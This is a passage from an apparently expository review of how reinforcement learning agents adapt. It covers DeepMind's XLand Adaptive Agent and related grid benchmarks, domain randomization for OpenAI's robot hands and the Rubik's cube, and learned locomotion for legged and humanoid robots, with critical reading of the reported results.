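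The researchers suggest that training gave AdA a preference either for black cubes or for objects on its left. These two tasks can't distinguish the explanations because the black cube is on the left in both. In a third task with the cubes swapped, AdA would turn right if it preferred black cubes and left if it preferred objects on its left. In either case, this is a small example of something like goal misgeneralization, since AdA walked competently to a place its stated goal did not call for.

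A single demonstration corrected the error. An expert controlled the agent's body for the first trial and went to the yellow cube, while AdA's memory recorded the inputs as usual. AdA took over in the second trial and reliably did the same. The bias therefore seems closer to a first guess that evidence can overturn than to a fixed preference for one destination. It is less clear why several unrewarded trials on the left did not also overturn it.

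AdA had never trained with such demonstrations. Across the hand-written tasks, they raised its median score for every number of trials, though not to the level of the demonstration. They worked well when the solution used one or two rules, but with three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of the rules and went back to exploring.

### Adapting to a partner

DeepMind trained a separate agent on an equal mixture of single-player tasks and tasks for two players with the same goal. In one hand-written task, an opaque wall separates the players, who have to pass objects over it in a certain order. Two copies of the agent got better at this task when given more trials.

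The researchers also compared two copies of the agent playing as a pair with one copy whose partner acted at random. On the 216 generated tasks that one player could solve alone, the pair of copies did much better. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the copies divided the work, but part of the gap may exist because a random partner can get in the way or trigger a dead end.

### What the adaptation depended on

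DeepMind varied several parts of the training separately, in most cases with one training run per setting. Across five runs of a smaller AdA, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, and the researchers report that the differences below are considerably larger than that.

A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, although such networks had learned to play slot machines well. When the researchers added attention over stored past states, the network reached most of the Transformer's performance. An XLand 2.0 episode can run to 1,800 steps, most of them probably irrelevant to the hidden rules, and attention lets the network look back at the few relevant ones.

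Agents trained on randomly drawn tasks did much worse than agents trained with prioritized level replay or with a filter like the one in the first XLand. Prioritized level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials.

The number of tasks also affected performance, which DeepMind had not tested in the first XLand. The researchers compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Networks of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger network. This supports the argument that variety favors general skill when a network would otherwise learn habits that suit only its training tasks. Even 200 million tasks are too many to memorize individually, so the larger network may have specialized in the smaller pool's 4,000 worlds or its 50,000 games.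 The experiment changed both numbers at once, so it can't separate their effects.

In another comparison, agents trained in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects instead of in varied worlds. There, performance began to fall once the Transformer had more than 42 million weights, whereas with varied worlds it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so the worlds may not account for the whole difference.

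Larger networks and longer memories generally improved adaptation, especially when the agent had many trials. Larger networks performed better when all were trained for the same number of steps, but when all used the same total computation, a Transformer with about 57 million weights performed best.

Agents trained on one to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When DeepMind trained agents on up to 24 trials, they continued to improve over episodes of more than 30 minutes. A longer memory increased this gain, but did not help without the longer training episodes. AdA had therefore learned to adapt over roughly the length of time that its training rewarded, and had not gained a general ability to keep learning.

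### Open versions and other approaches

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers could not directly repeat the experiment. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt its system of rules on a flat grid that can run millions of steps per second. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns them into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer solve the task in that trial. The agents in these experiments were not told the rules or the goal.

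The researchers trained a recurrent network with the method of Duan and colleagues and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 trials each. Its performance was far from optimal, especially on the tasks that were hardest for it. On the most varied set of tasks, it was still far from optimal after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's result, because the training was much simpler and the network was the plain recurrent kind that had failed in XLand 2.0. But it shows that a huge amount of varied experience is not enough by itself.

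Nikulin and colleagues also ran a stricter test of generalization than DeepMind's 1,000 generated tasks, which combined goals and rules in new ways but included no new types of goal. They trained the network on every type of rule but only some types of goal, then tested it on the types of goal they had left out. It scored much lower on these than on the training goals, even in the simplest collection.

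Another approach is to train a network on records of other agents learning. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU-hours to collect such records for 28,876 grid tasks, about 100 billion steps in total. They also tested *Algorithm Distillation*, which trains a Transformer to predict an agent's next action from a long history in which the agent's results gradually improve. A network that predicts these histories well should reproduce the improvement when it acts.

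It did so only in part. On unseen tasks from the simplest collection, its average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts, while the agents whose records it had learned from finished at an average of 0.915 on their own tasks. On the harder collection, it improved on tasks with few rules but struggled with longer chains of rules, even on tasks from its training data. A second method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict expert actions and did not adapt even on the simplest tasks, which the researchers attribute to the agent's partial view of its surroundings. Neither method rewards the network for outcomes, so the results are evidence of how hard this kind of adaptation is to learn, but they provide little evidence about what outcome reward selects for.

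*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) presents ORBIT, which trains a language model by rewarding its total result over several attempts at a game. The model trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and is tested on others, such as Mastermind and Maze. The test games have different rules, observations and best strategies, so they differ more from the training games than new tasks drawn from a single generator would.

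*ICR-RL* (2025) challenges the need for such training. It criticizes OmniRL, an agent trained on a vast set of generated tasks with randomized rules and rewards, for depending on massive specialized training. It instead proposes turning reinforcement learning into a prediction problem and giving that problem to a general-purpose model that has never trained on acting. Such an agent can adapt because its designers supplied the learning procedure, so test-time adaptation alone is not evidence that outcome reward selected for the ability to adapt. The evidence is better for AdA, because DeepMind did not program a procedure for learning the hidden rules, and how well AdA learned them varied with the tasks and the number of trials in its training.

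## Robot hands trained in randomized simulation

DeepMind tested its XLand agents in the same simulator it used to train them. A robot policy trained in simulation has to work on a physical robot, so the real machine is itself a held-out condition. Robot trials are slow and wear out the hardware, so most of the results below come from ten to thirty trials per policy, whereas DeepMind could run thousands of episodes.

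### The reality gap

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *reality gap* for the differences between a simulator and the world. Some are errors in quantities the simulator includes, such as joint friction. Engineers can reduce these errors by tuning the simulator to match recordings from the robot, but this is slow and error-prone. Other differences come from effects that simulators leave out, such as parts that bend, slack in the gears, and wear. Training a policy by trial and error makes the problem worse, because the policy tends to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist on the robot.

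Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only computer-generated images, which they made varied rather than realistic. Each image had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects. On 480 photographs of a real table, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

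The network handled variation best when its training images had included similar variation. Its accuracy on real photographs fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 random textures. When the researchers left the irrelevant objects out of the training images, its average error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A robot arm used two of these detectors to pick up objects and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. Ordinary motion-planning software chose the arm's movements, so the result is little evidence about learned control. Tobin and colleagues also credit earlier researchers who randomized physics instead of images. One group trained a policy in simulation to pivot a tool in a gripper while friction and delays varied, and the policy worked on a real robot.

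### Pushing a puck for a yes-or-no reward

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to push a puck to a target on a table with a robot arm. The reward was 0 at each step with the puck within 7 cm of the target and −1 at every other step, with no bonus for touching the puck or moving it closer.

An untrained arm rarely pushes a puck to the right place, so the researchers used *hindsight experience replay*. This method replaces the target in a recorded episode with a place the puck reached. If the puck should have gone left but went right, the altered record shows a successful push to the right. The reward rule stays the same, and the policy gets many more examples of success.

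At the start of each episode, the simulator randomized the physics by drawing new values for 95 quantities from wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value, and the damping in each joint from a fifth to twenty times its normal value. The researchers hardly calibrated the simulator, and the simulated and real arms followed clearly different paths when given the same commands.

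They compared four policies:

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized training, last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized training, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly mattered, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the percentages correspond to 25 successes in 28 trials with memory and 8 in 12 without, and chance could produce that difference.

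Some kinds of variation mattered more than others. A policy trained without random delays between actions succeeded in 29% of real trials, and one trained without sensor noise succeeded in 25%. A policy trained without varying the masses of the arm's parts succeeded in 64%.

The researchers also ran a small test of conditions absent from training. They attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, and the policy succeeded in 91% of trials. It corrected the puck's position after an overshoot and sometimes pressed on one edge to tip the puck up before sliding it onto the target, although the reward specified neither behavior. This is the clearest case of selected steering among the robot experiments described here, but it covers only one puck and a 30 cm by 30 cm area of table.

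### Turning a block in the hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI applied randomized simulation to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a tendon-driven robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand must turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Each time the block comes within about 23 degrees of the target, a new target appears, until the hand drops the block.

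A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and either the same system or three cameras tracked the block. The policy used none of the hand's touch sensors. About 12 times a second, it chose how far each joint should move.

In ten trials on the robot, the policy reached an average of 18.8 targets in a row. Results ranged from 1 to 50, the maximum per trial. Performance depended heavily on the setup. When OpenAI reran the same policy in 2019, after changing the hardware, it averaged 4.0 targets.

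The original success had taken months of tuning the randomization ranges by hand. According to Chen and colleagues, designers usually begin by calibrating the simulator to the robot, so that random variation around the calibrated values is likely to include the real values. OpenAI's team then repeatedly adjusted the ranges and checked the results on the robot. Its next project automated the adjustment.

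### What the Rubik's cube policy had to learn

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of hand to manipulate a harder object, a Rubik's cube. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of face turns from the state of the cube, and the policy physically carried them out.

Turning the top face of the cube had proved far easier than turning the others, so the policy only had to turn that face. The system divided the solver's moves into two kinds of *subgoal*. A *flip* turns the whole cube to put a different face on top, and a *rotation* turns the top face by 90 degrees.

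During training, the simulator chose flips and rotations at random, without the solver, so training did not favor solved cubes over scrambled ones. In the main robot trials, OpenAI started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it.

The reward was not pure outcome reward. As in the 2018 project, it had three parts:

- the reduction in the cube's distance from the subgoal since the previous step, which is negative if the distance grew
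- 5 points for reaching a subgoal
- a penalty of 20 points for dropping the cube

The first part of the reward is shaped, but only mildly, because moving the cube closer to the goal and then back again earns no net reward. The reward depends only on the cube, so the policy had to learn its grip and finger movements from their effect on the cube.

The policy received the subgoal and noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube, but not the reward. A second network, used only in training to estimate future reward, received exact values from the simulator.

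### Automatic domain randomization

*Automatic domain randomization*, or ADR, replaces hand-picked ranges with ranges that grow as the policy improves. Each randomized quantity, such as cube size or friction, has a lower and an upper edge. The procedure for training the policy works as follows:

1. Both edges of every range start at the value calibrated for the real robot. The first training therefore takes place in a single simulated world.
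2. About half the time, the system tests an edge. It picks one quantity at random, sets it to its lowest or highest allowed value, and draws all the others from their current ranges. It then records how many subgoals the policy reaches before the episode ends.
3. After 240 results for an edge, it calculates their average. If the average is at least 20 subgoals, it moves the edge outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inwards by the same amount. Otherwise the edge stays where it is. The count then starts again.
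4. The rest of the time, it draws every quantity from its current range and uses the episodes for training. The policy also learns from the episodes that test edges.

The step of 0.02 applies to a setting λ that each quantity has its own formula for. For the cube, the formula is

size = 5.7 cm × exp(0.15 λ).

At the start λ can only be 0, so every cube measures 5.7 cm. The first outward step at the upper edge raises the maximum λ to 0.02, which makes the largest cube about 0.3% bigger. By the end of training, cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, or about 50 net steps in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

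ADR is therefore an automatic curriculum for physics. It resembles XLand's filter for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, except that it adjusts the limits of a range instead of accepting or rejecting individual tasks. To measure how far the ranges have spread, Akkaya and colleagues use

H = (1/d) × Σ log(upper edgeᵢ − lower edgeᵢ),

where d is the number of quantities. They call this *ADR entropy*. A range of width 1 contributes 0, and wider ranges contribute more. The best Rubik's cube policy reached 0.479. The hand-picked ranges from 2018 scored at most −0.569, so the automatic ranges were typically almost three times as wide.

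No range of simulator parameters can cover an effect that the simulator leaves out. To prepare the policy for such effects, Akkaya and colleagues added a second network that interfered with the hand's actions and pushed on the pieces of the cube. Its weights were random and redrawn in each episode. These random networks prepared the policy for new simulated conditions better than opponents trained to make it fail, which the researchers attribute to the random networks' greater diversity.

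Training the cube policy took several months and the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. During that time the researchers changed the simulation, the ADR procedure and the network. They used distillation to switch networks instead of training each new one from scratch.

### Testing ADR on the block

The researchers first compared training methods on the simpler block task. They ran each policy for 500 simulated trials with the hand-picked ranges and for 10 trials on the robot. The table gives the average number of targets reached in a row, up to 50:

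| Policy | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-picked ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because the two policies had the same reward, network and training time, and differed only in the simulated worlds they trained on. They scored about the same in simulation, but on the robot the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets. This is direct evidence that the task distribution can determine whether an ability transfers outside training, even when the reward is the same.

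The comparison favours ADR in one respect, because OpenAI had chosen the manual ranges for its 2018 setup and did not adjust them to the new hardware. Months of retuning might have narrowed the difference, as the 2018 result suggests.

Starting with narrow ranges also sped up learning. In a separate simulated test, policies trained on wide, fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than the ADR policy, and those with the widest ranges learned slowest. Akkaya and colleagues expect that on a hard enough task, policies trained this way would never begin to learn.

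Careful modelling mattered even with randomization. The team recalibrated its simulated hand and added tendons that made the finger joints bend together as they do on the robot. On a simplified cube, a policy trained with the improved hand model averaged 14.3 face rotations over ten trials on the real robot, compared with 4.8 for a policy trained with the old one.

### The Rubik's cube on the real hand

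For the robot trials, the researchers used one randomly generated scramble that takes 26 quarter turns, the most any position can require. The hand had to complete 43 subgoals, 26 rotations and 17 flips, to apply it. Going from solved to scrambled is as hard for the hand as the reverse, so they counted a complete scramble as solving the cube and 22 subgoals as half a solve. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one subgoal or reached 50 subgoals, the last few of which reversed the scramble.

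Cameras always supplied the cube's position and orientation. Most trials used a modified Giiker cube, a commercial "smart" cube, whose internal sensors sent the angles of its six faces by Bluetooth. The others used an ordinary cube, and the network also estimated the face angles from camera images. Each centre sticker had a corner cut out so that the network could tell which way the face had turned.

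Each row covers ten trials. The last column, calculated from the individual trial results, is the share of attempted subgoals that the hand completed.

| Training ranges | Face angles from | Average subgoals | Half scramble | Full scramble | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, 2 weeks | Cube sensors | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 64% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Cube sensors | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 79% |
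| ADR, months of training | Cube sensors | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| ADR, best policy | Cube sensors | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 97% |
| ADR, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 93% |

The best policy solved a full scramble in two of ten trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Its success rate on individual subgoals is better measured, because over those ten trials, which used cube sensors, it completed 268 subgoals and failed at eight. At that rate of about 97%, it would complete the 43 subgoals in a row that a full scramble requires only about 28% of the time.

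The hand was therefore fairly reliable at reaching a single subgoal, but it could not recover from its most serious mistake, dropping the cube, which ended the trial. Longer tasks give it more chances to drop the cube, so the full-scramble success rate understates how well the policy controls the cube from moment to moment.

### Was "solving" the right word?

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* used a separate solver for the puzzle, though its title could easily suggest that the network had learned to solve it. The abstract omits the solver, the success rates, and the fact that the best results needed a cube with sensors inside. With cameras alone, the hand did not solve any fully scrambled cubes.

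The body of the paper gives all of these details. Akkaya and colleagues write that the difficulty lay in sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". They also note that the other cube-solving robots they know of were built for the job, while theirs uses a general-purpose hand. On that reading, the cube is a test of dexterity, and using a standard solver is a sensible engineering choice.

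The complete system steers towards a solved cube because programmers connected a solver to the policy. Training selected the policy only for steering towards the next flip or quarter turn, and the experiment gives no evidence that the policy learned to plan a whole solution.

### Does the policy adapt while it runs?

Akkaya and colleagues suspected that the policy learned about its particular robot while controlling it, since ADR produced too many simulated worlds to memorize. The task never changed, so they looked only for adaptation to physics.

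They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each, and measured how long each flip took and how often the policy failed. After the 10th and 30th flips, they did one of three things.

The cleanest test wiped the policy's memory without changing the physics or the cube's position. The next flips took longer, and then the policy sped up again. Without any interference, the policy took about 4 seconds per flip after settling in, roughly 1.6 seconds less than for its first. The slowdown after a wipe was much smaller than 1.6 seconds, so much of the early improvement probably came from getting the cube into a good position. In DeepMind's changed-goal test, by contrast, clearing an XLand agent's memory made almost no difference.

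**Changing the physics.** The simulator drew new values for all the randomized quantities while the policy kept its memory. The policy slowed down and then recovered, as before, but it failed more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers suggest that it kept acting as if the old physics still applied.

When one randomly chosen joint stopped moving, the failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted. The policy never did quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start, perhaps because its memory had already settled into representing a working hand. Both did worse than a policy with an intact hand.

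The timings include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Including the other trials would have made even a policy that learned nothing seem to speed up, because the hardest simulated worlds would have dropped out early. The researchers report similar results for rotations.

They also trained small networks to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a physical quantity such as the cube's size was above or below average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to chance. Accuracy later rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The policy that turned blocks kept more information about mass, possibly because it tossed the block to flip it, while the cube policy moved more deliberately.

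A finer version of the test divided cube sizes into eight equal ranges, so random guessing meant 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off at around 2 bits, roughly equivalent to guessing randomly among four ranges. The policy apparently stored a rough estimate of the cube's size, which may have been all it needed.

Policies trained on wider ranges stored more information. After 4.8 seconds, the small network judged the block's size correctly 68% of the time for the policy with the least varied training and 83% of the time for the policy with the most varied, out of four tested. The more varied policies had also trained longer, which may explain part of the trend.

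Being able to read a quantity from the policy's memory doesn't show that the policy uses it. The memory-wipe test provides partial evidence, since it shows that the policy's speed depends on something in its memory. A more direct test, which Akkaya and colleagues did not report, would replace the stored estimate of the cube's size with a wrong one and check whether the fingers moved as if the cube were that size.

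### Gloves, blankets and a plush giraffe

The team also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these disturbances, but it still managed several flips and rotations under each.

These demonstrations suit the test of recovering from obstacles, and they show that the policy can continue under such conditions. But the researchers didn't count successes and failures, so the demonstrations don't show how reliably it continues, how much worse the hand did with a glove on, or whether it would have completed a scramble.

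The ordinary trials show recovery in more detail. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, and the best policies usually turned it back before continuing to the original subgoal. Training rewarded this directly, because each subgoal specifies the angles of all six faces, and a wrongly turned face increases the distance from it. When a face would not turn, the policy often changed its grip and tried again. This is the better example of selected steering, because the reward didn't specify the change of grip.

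The researchers also noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a rotation for a while. They suggest this happened because, after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube, the memory the policy uses to adapt no longer held what it had learned about flipping.

### Later hands

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used randomized simulation to train a policy for a different hand, the Allegro Hand, in a different simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym. It also trained a network to estimate the object's position and orientation from camera images. The policy learned to adapt to a wide range of simulated conditions and then worked on the real hand, so OpenAI's success did not depend on one hand or one simulator.

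Randomized training has also helped robots with simpler grippers. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to push a block into a slightly larger hole, varying the hole's position, the fit and the size of the arm's movements. After this training, a real arm learned to plug in an electrical connector and to fit a gear onto a shaft, each within 20 trials.

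Their method forms a probability distribution over possible tasks from experience in earlier trials, then acts on it much as Thompson sampling does. In simulation, the training reward measured the distance to a complete insertion, but during adaptation on the real robot the only signal was whether the part had gone in far enough.

Research on in-hand manipulation has since broadened. *From Simple to Complex Skills* (2025), a paper on reorienting objects in the hand, cites both of OpenAI's projects and later systems that turn new and complex shapes or rely only on touch. Some newer methods also learn from people. One is DexTrack, a 2025 controller that tracks reference movements taken from humans, which is cited in *DexHOT* (2026), a paper on transferring configurations of hand and object. Training a hand to follow human movements may improve manipulation, but it also partly specifies those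 movements, so the hand's success is weaker evidence of selected steering than Peng's puck.

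## Walking robots trained in randomized simulation

The robot hands operated on a laboratory bench, where researchers chose nearly every disturbance. A legged robot outdoors has to cope with mud that gives way, grass that catches its feet and stones that roll. Simulators reproduce little of this, so walking through a forest tests a policy well outside its training conditions.

### A teacher that knows the physics

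A simulator holds exact values for friction, load and the height of the ground, but a real robot can't measure most of them. The usual solution is to train two policies. A *teacher* learns by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact values. A *student* then learns to copy the teacher using only the real robot's sensors. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) calls this *privileged learning*.

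Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used it to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk without cameras. The policy sensed only the robot's joints and the motion of its body. The training had two stages:

1. The teacher received the robot's state, the friction, the forces on its feet and the height of the ground at nine points around each foot. It learned to walk in commanded directions while condensing this hidden information into a short list of numbers, l.
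2. The student received the last two seconds of the robot's own motion. It controlled the simulated robot, and at each step training compared its action a and its own version of l with the teacher's:

error = (a_teacher − a_student)² + (l_teacher − l_student)².

The student can reduce this error only by working out the hidden conditions from how the robot moves. For instance, a foot that stops earlier than expected suggests a step. The slot-machine networks learned to make the same kind of inference from their rewards.

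The simulator varied friction and pushed the robot at random, and an automatic curriculum chose the terrain. It favoured terrain on which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second between 50% and 90% of the time.

When Lee and colleagues trained a student network directly by reinforcement learning, with the same reward but no teacher, it failed to learn to balance and walk. Giving the controller two seconds of memory, rather than a single snapshot of the robot's state, reduced its drift under a sideways push by 35.5%.

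### Mud, snow and an underground race

The simulated ground was always rigid and consisted of hills, steps and stairs. The real robots walked through mud, snow, running water, rubble and thick vegetation with no further training. In a forest, the learned controller never failed, while an earlier hand-designed controller often failed on loose branches, vegetation and mud. It was also faster, walking at 0.45 metres per second on moss, compared with 0.20 for the hand-designed one.

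A team then used the controller in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which robots explored an underground site. Two robots completed four 60-minute missions without a locomotion failure. This is a small sample, since a controller that fails in one mission out of three would still have about a 20% chance of getting through four without a failure.

In controlled tests, the robot could climb steps up to 13.4 cm high while carrying a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its own weight. The simulator had never included such a load. With the older controller, the robot couldn't climb any step while carrying it.

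The robot also showed a *foot-trapping reflex*. When a front foot hit a step, the robot raised it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm compared with a maximum of 12.9 cm on flat ground. Lee and colleagues write that such reflexes "were not specified in any way during training". Whether that is accurate depends on the reward used in training.

### The terms of the reward

The teacher's reward at each step is the weighted sum of seven terms:

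| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Moving in the commanded direction, up to 0.6 m/s | 0.05 |
| Turning | Turning in the commanded direction, up to a set rate | 0.05 |
| Steadiness | Little sideways motion, rolling or pitching | 0.04 |
| Foot clearance | The share of swinging feet that are higher than the ground around them | 0.01 |
| Body collisions | Penalty for ground contact by any part except the feet | 0.02 |
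| Smoothness | Penalty for abrupt changes in the planned path of the feet | 0.025 |
| Motor effort | Penalty for total torque | 0.00002 |

The reward terms for speed and turning describe what an operator wants, and the other terms encourage a particular way of walking. The designers also supplied a basic stepping rhythm, which the policy adjusted.

The clearance term rewards the robot for lifting a swinging foot above nearby ground, which is what the reflex does. Its weight is small, though. For a command to walk straight ahead, the unweighted speed term is

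exp(−2 × (v − 0.6)²),

where v is the speed in the commanded direction, as long as it is below 0.6. At 0.4 metres per second, this contributes 0.046 to the reward after weighting. If a trapped foot stops the robot, it contributes 0.024, a loss of 0.022 per step. The gait lifts two feet at a time, so one low foot loses half of the clearance reward, or 0.005. Losing speed therefore costs over four times as much as the low foot.

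The teacher knew the height of the ground, so it had an incentive to lift its feet over steps even without the clearance term. The student then learned to copy that lift when a collision revealed a step. Nobody specified the collision as a trigger, but the reward did specify part of the lift, so the claim by Lee and colleagues is too strong. The student also learned by imitation, so outcome selection affected it only indirectly.

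### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) took a different approach, with two training stages. They first used reinforcement learning to train a base policy that received an eight-number summary of the hidden conditions, including load, motor strength, friction and ground height. They then trained a separate *adaptation module* to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and actions. The base policy stayed the same and used the estimate in place of the true summary. On the real robot, a 12 kg four-legged machine called the A1, the module updated its estimate ten times a second.

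In simulation, they tested each method under conditions that were slightly more extreme than in training and changed about once a second. The results are averages over three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes per policy.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true summary | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Policy trained on varied physics with no summary | 62.4% |
| Policy that estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
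| Base policy with the adaptation module removed | 52.1% |
| Method that searches for a good summary using new experience | 41.7% |

Removing the module lowered performance by 21 percentage points, but that comparison exaggerates the module's benefit because the base policy had learned to rely on an input it no longer received. The policy trained without the summary is a fairer comparison, and the policy with adaptation outperformed it by 11 points.

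The robot walked on sand, mud, dirt and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail, 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and 90% on an oily sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. Indoors, it carried loads of up to its own weight with a high success rate. With loads above 8 kg, the version without adaptation rarely fell but stopped moving forward. Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials per method indoors, and fewer when a method failed badly.

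In the oil test, two of the estimated numbers changed when the robot began to slip. They kept their new values after the gait recovered, while the surface was still slippery, so the estimate reflected the ground and not just the moment of slipping.

The reward had ten terms. One rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second, and the rest penalized things like sideways motion, tilting, mechanical work, hard impacts and slipping feet. The robot learned to stand still when these penalties were at full strength from the start, so the researchers began with weak penalties and gradually increased them. No term rewarded lifting the feet. The researchers relied on uneven simulated ground to teach that, so the robot's ability to climb steps is better evidence of selected steering than ANYmal's reflex is. The evidence from the robot's recovery after slipping is mixed, because the reward did penalize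 slipping and tilting.

### One policy for many bodies

The robots above had fixed bodies. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, without telling the policy which body it had. As with the Adaptive Agent, an episode could contain several trials, and the policy kept its memory after a fall.

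They tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it hadn't trained on, with 1,000 environments for each. The score was the average progress towards a random goal, from 0 to 1. The policy scored 0.96 on its first attempt and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of specialist policies trained on each robot. A network that knew the robot's measurements but had a short memory scored 0.78, so long memory helped more here than a description of the body. A plain recurrent network scored only 0.37.

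On real robots, the researchers tried several kinds of damage:

- They locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. It tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds.
- They disabled the wheels of a rolling robot. It switched to walking, then went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.
- They cut off the lower legs of a robot. It stepped in place until it began to swing its thighs widely, and then moved forward. The main text puts this at seven or eight seconds, a caption at tens of seconds.
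- They made a robot balance on two legs without ankle motors. It fell in the first trial and walked steadily in the third.

These examples fit the definition of steering well, because the robot kept moving as commanded by changing its method. The reward terms common to all the bodies cover the commanded speed and turning, staying upright, a normal body height, steadiness, smooth joint movement and low torque. None of them directly rewards a three-legged gait or wider thigh swings. Returning to the wheels is weaker evidence, since rolling takes less effort and the reward penalized torque. Detecting a change in the body was already useful during training, which included sudden disturbances. Liu and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and don't report the number of attempts, so the simulated scores are better evidence of reliability.

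Other projects that give the policy a description of the robot's body show where this kind of transfer fails. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one policy on 50 robots and up to ten million variations of them. The policy controlled two real four-legged robots very well, even when the robot being tested was left out of training. A real humanoid, the Booster T1, walked forwards and sideways but regularly fell when turning or walking backwards. Another humanoid, the Unitree H1, walked well only when it was included in training.

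Getting up from the ground transferred less well. The policy in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) succeeded 72% of the time on one small humanoid left out of training, but only 17% to 42% on six others.

Shaped rewards may favour robots with simple bodies during training, because a penalty summed over joints is larger for a robot with more joints. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) divided such terms by the number of joints or legs. In simulation, its policy earned an average return of 5.0, against 1.1 without the correction. The policy also controlled two real four-legged robots standing on four, three or two legs.

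### Humanoids on stairs and gaps

Humanoid robots have less margin for error, because a foot that lands on the edge of a stair may slip. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid with depth cameras completed a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in six of ten trials, and several failures came from feet landing on an edge. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid also slipped on a stair edge and fell. The robot used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stop and stand before switching between them.

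Later systems did better, though on different robots and courses. *SSR* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tested a single policy in 20 trials per terrain. The policy climbed and descended ordinary stairs every time. It crossed a 90 cm gap in 17 trials and climbed a 45 cm platform in 19, although the largest gaps and platforms in training were 80 cm and 40 cm. Outdoors, the robot walked 1.3 km in 40 minutes without a reset. When someone pushed it from behind on the way downstairs, it still placed its foot on the flat part of the step.

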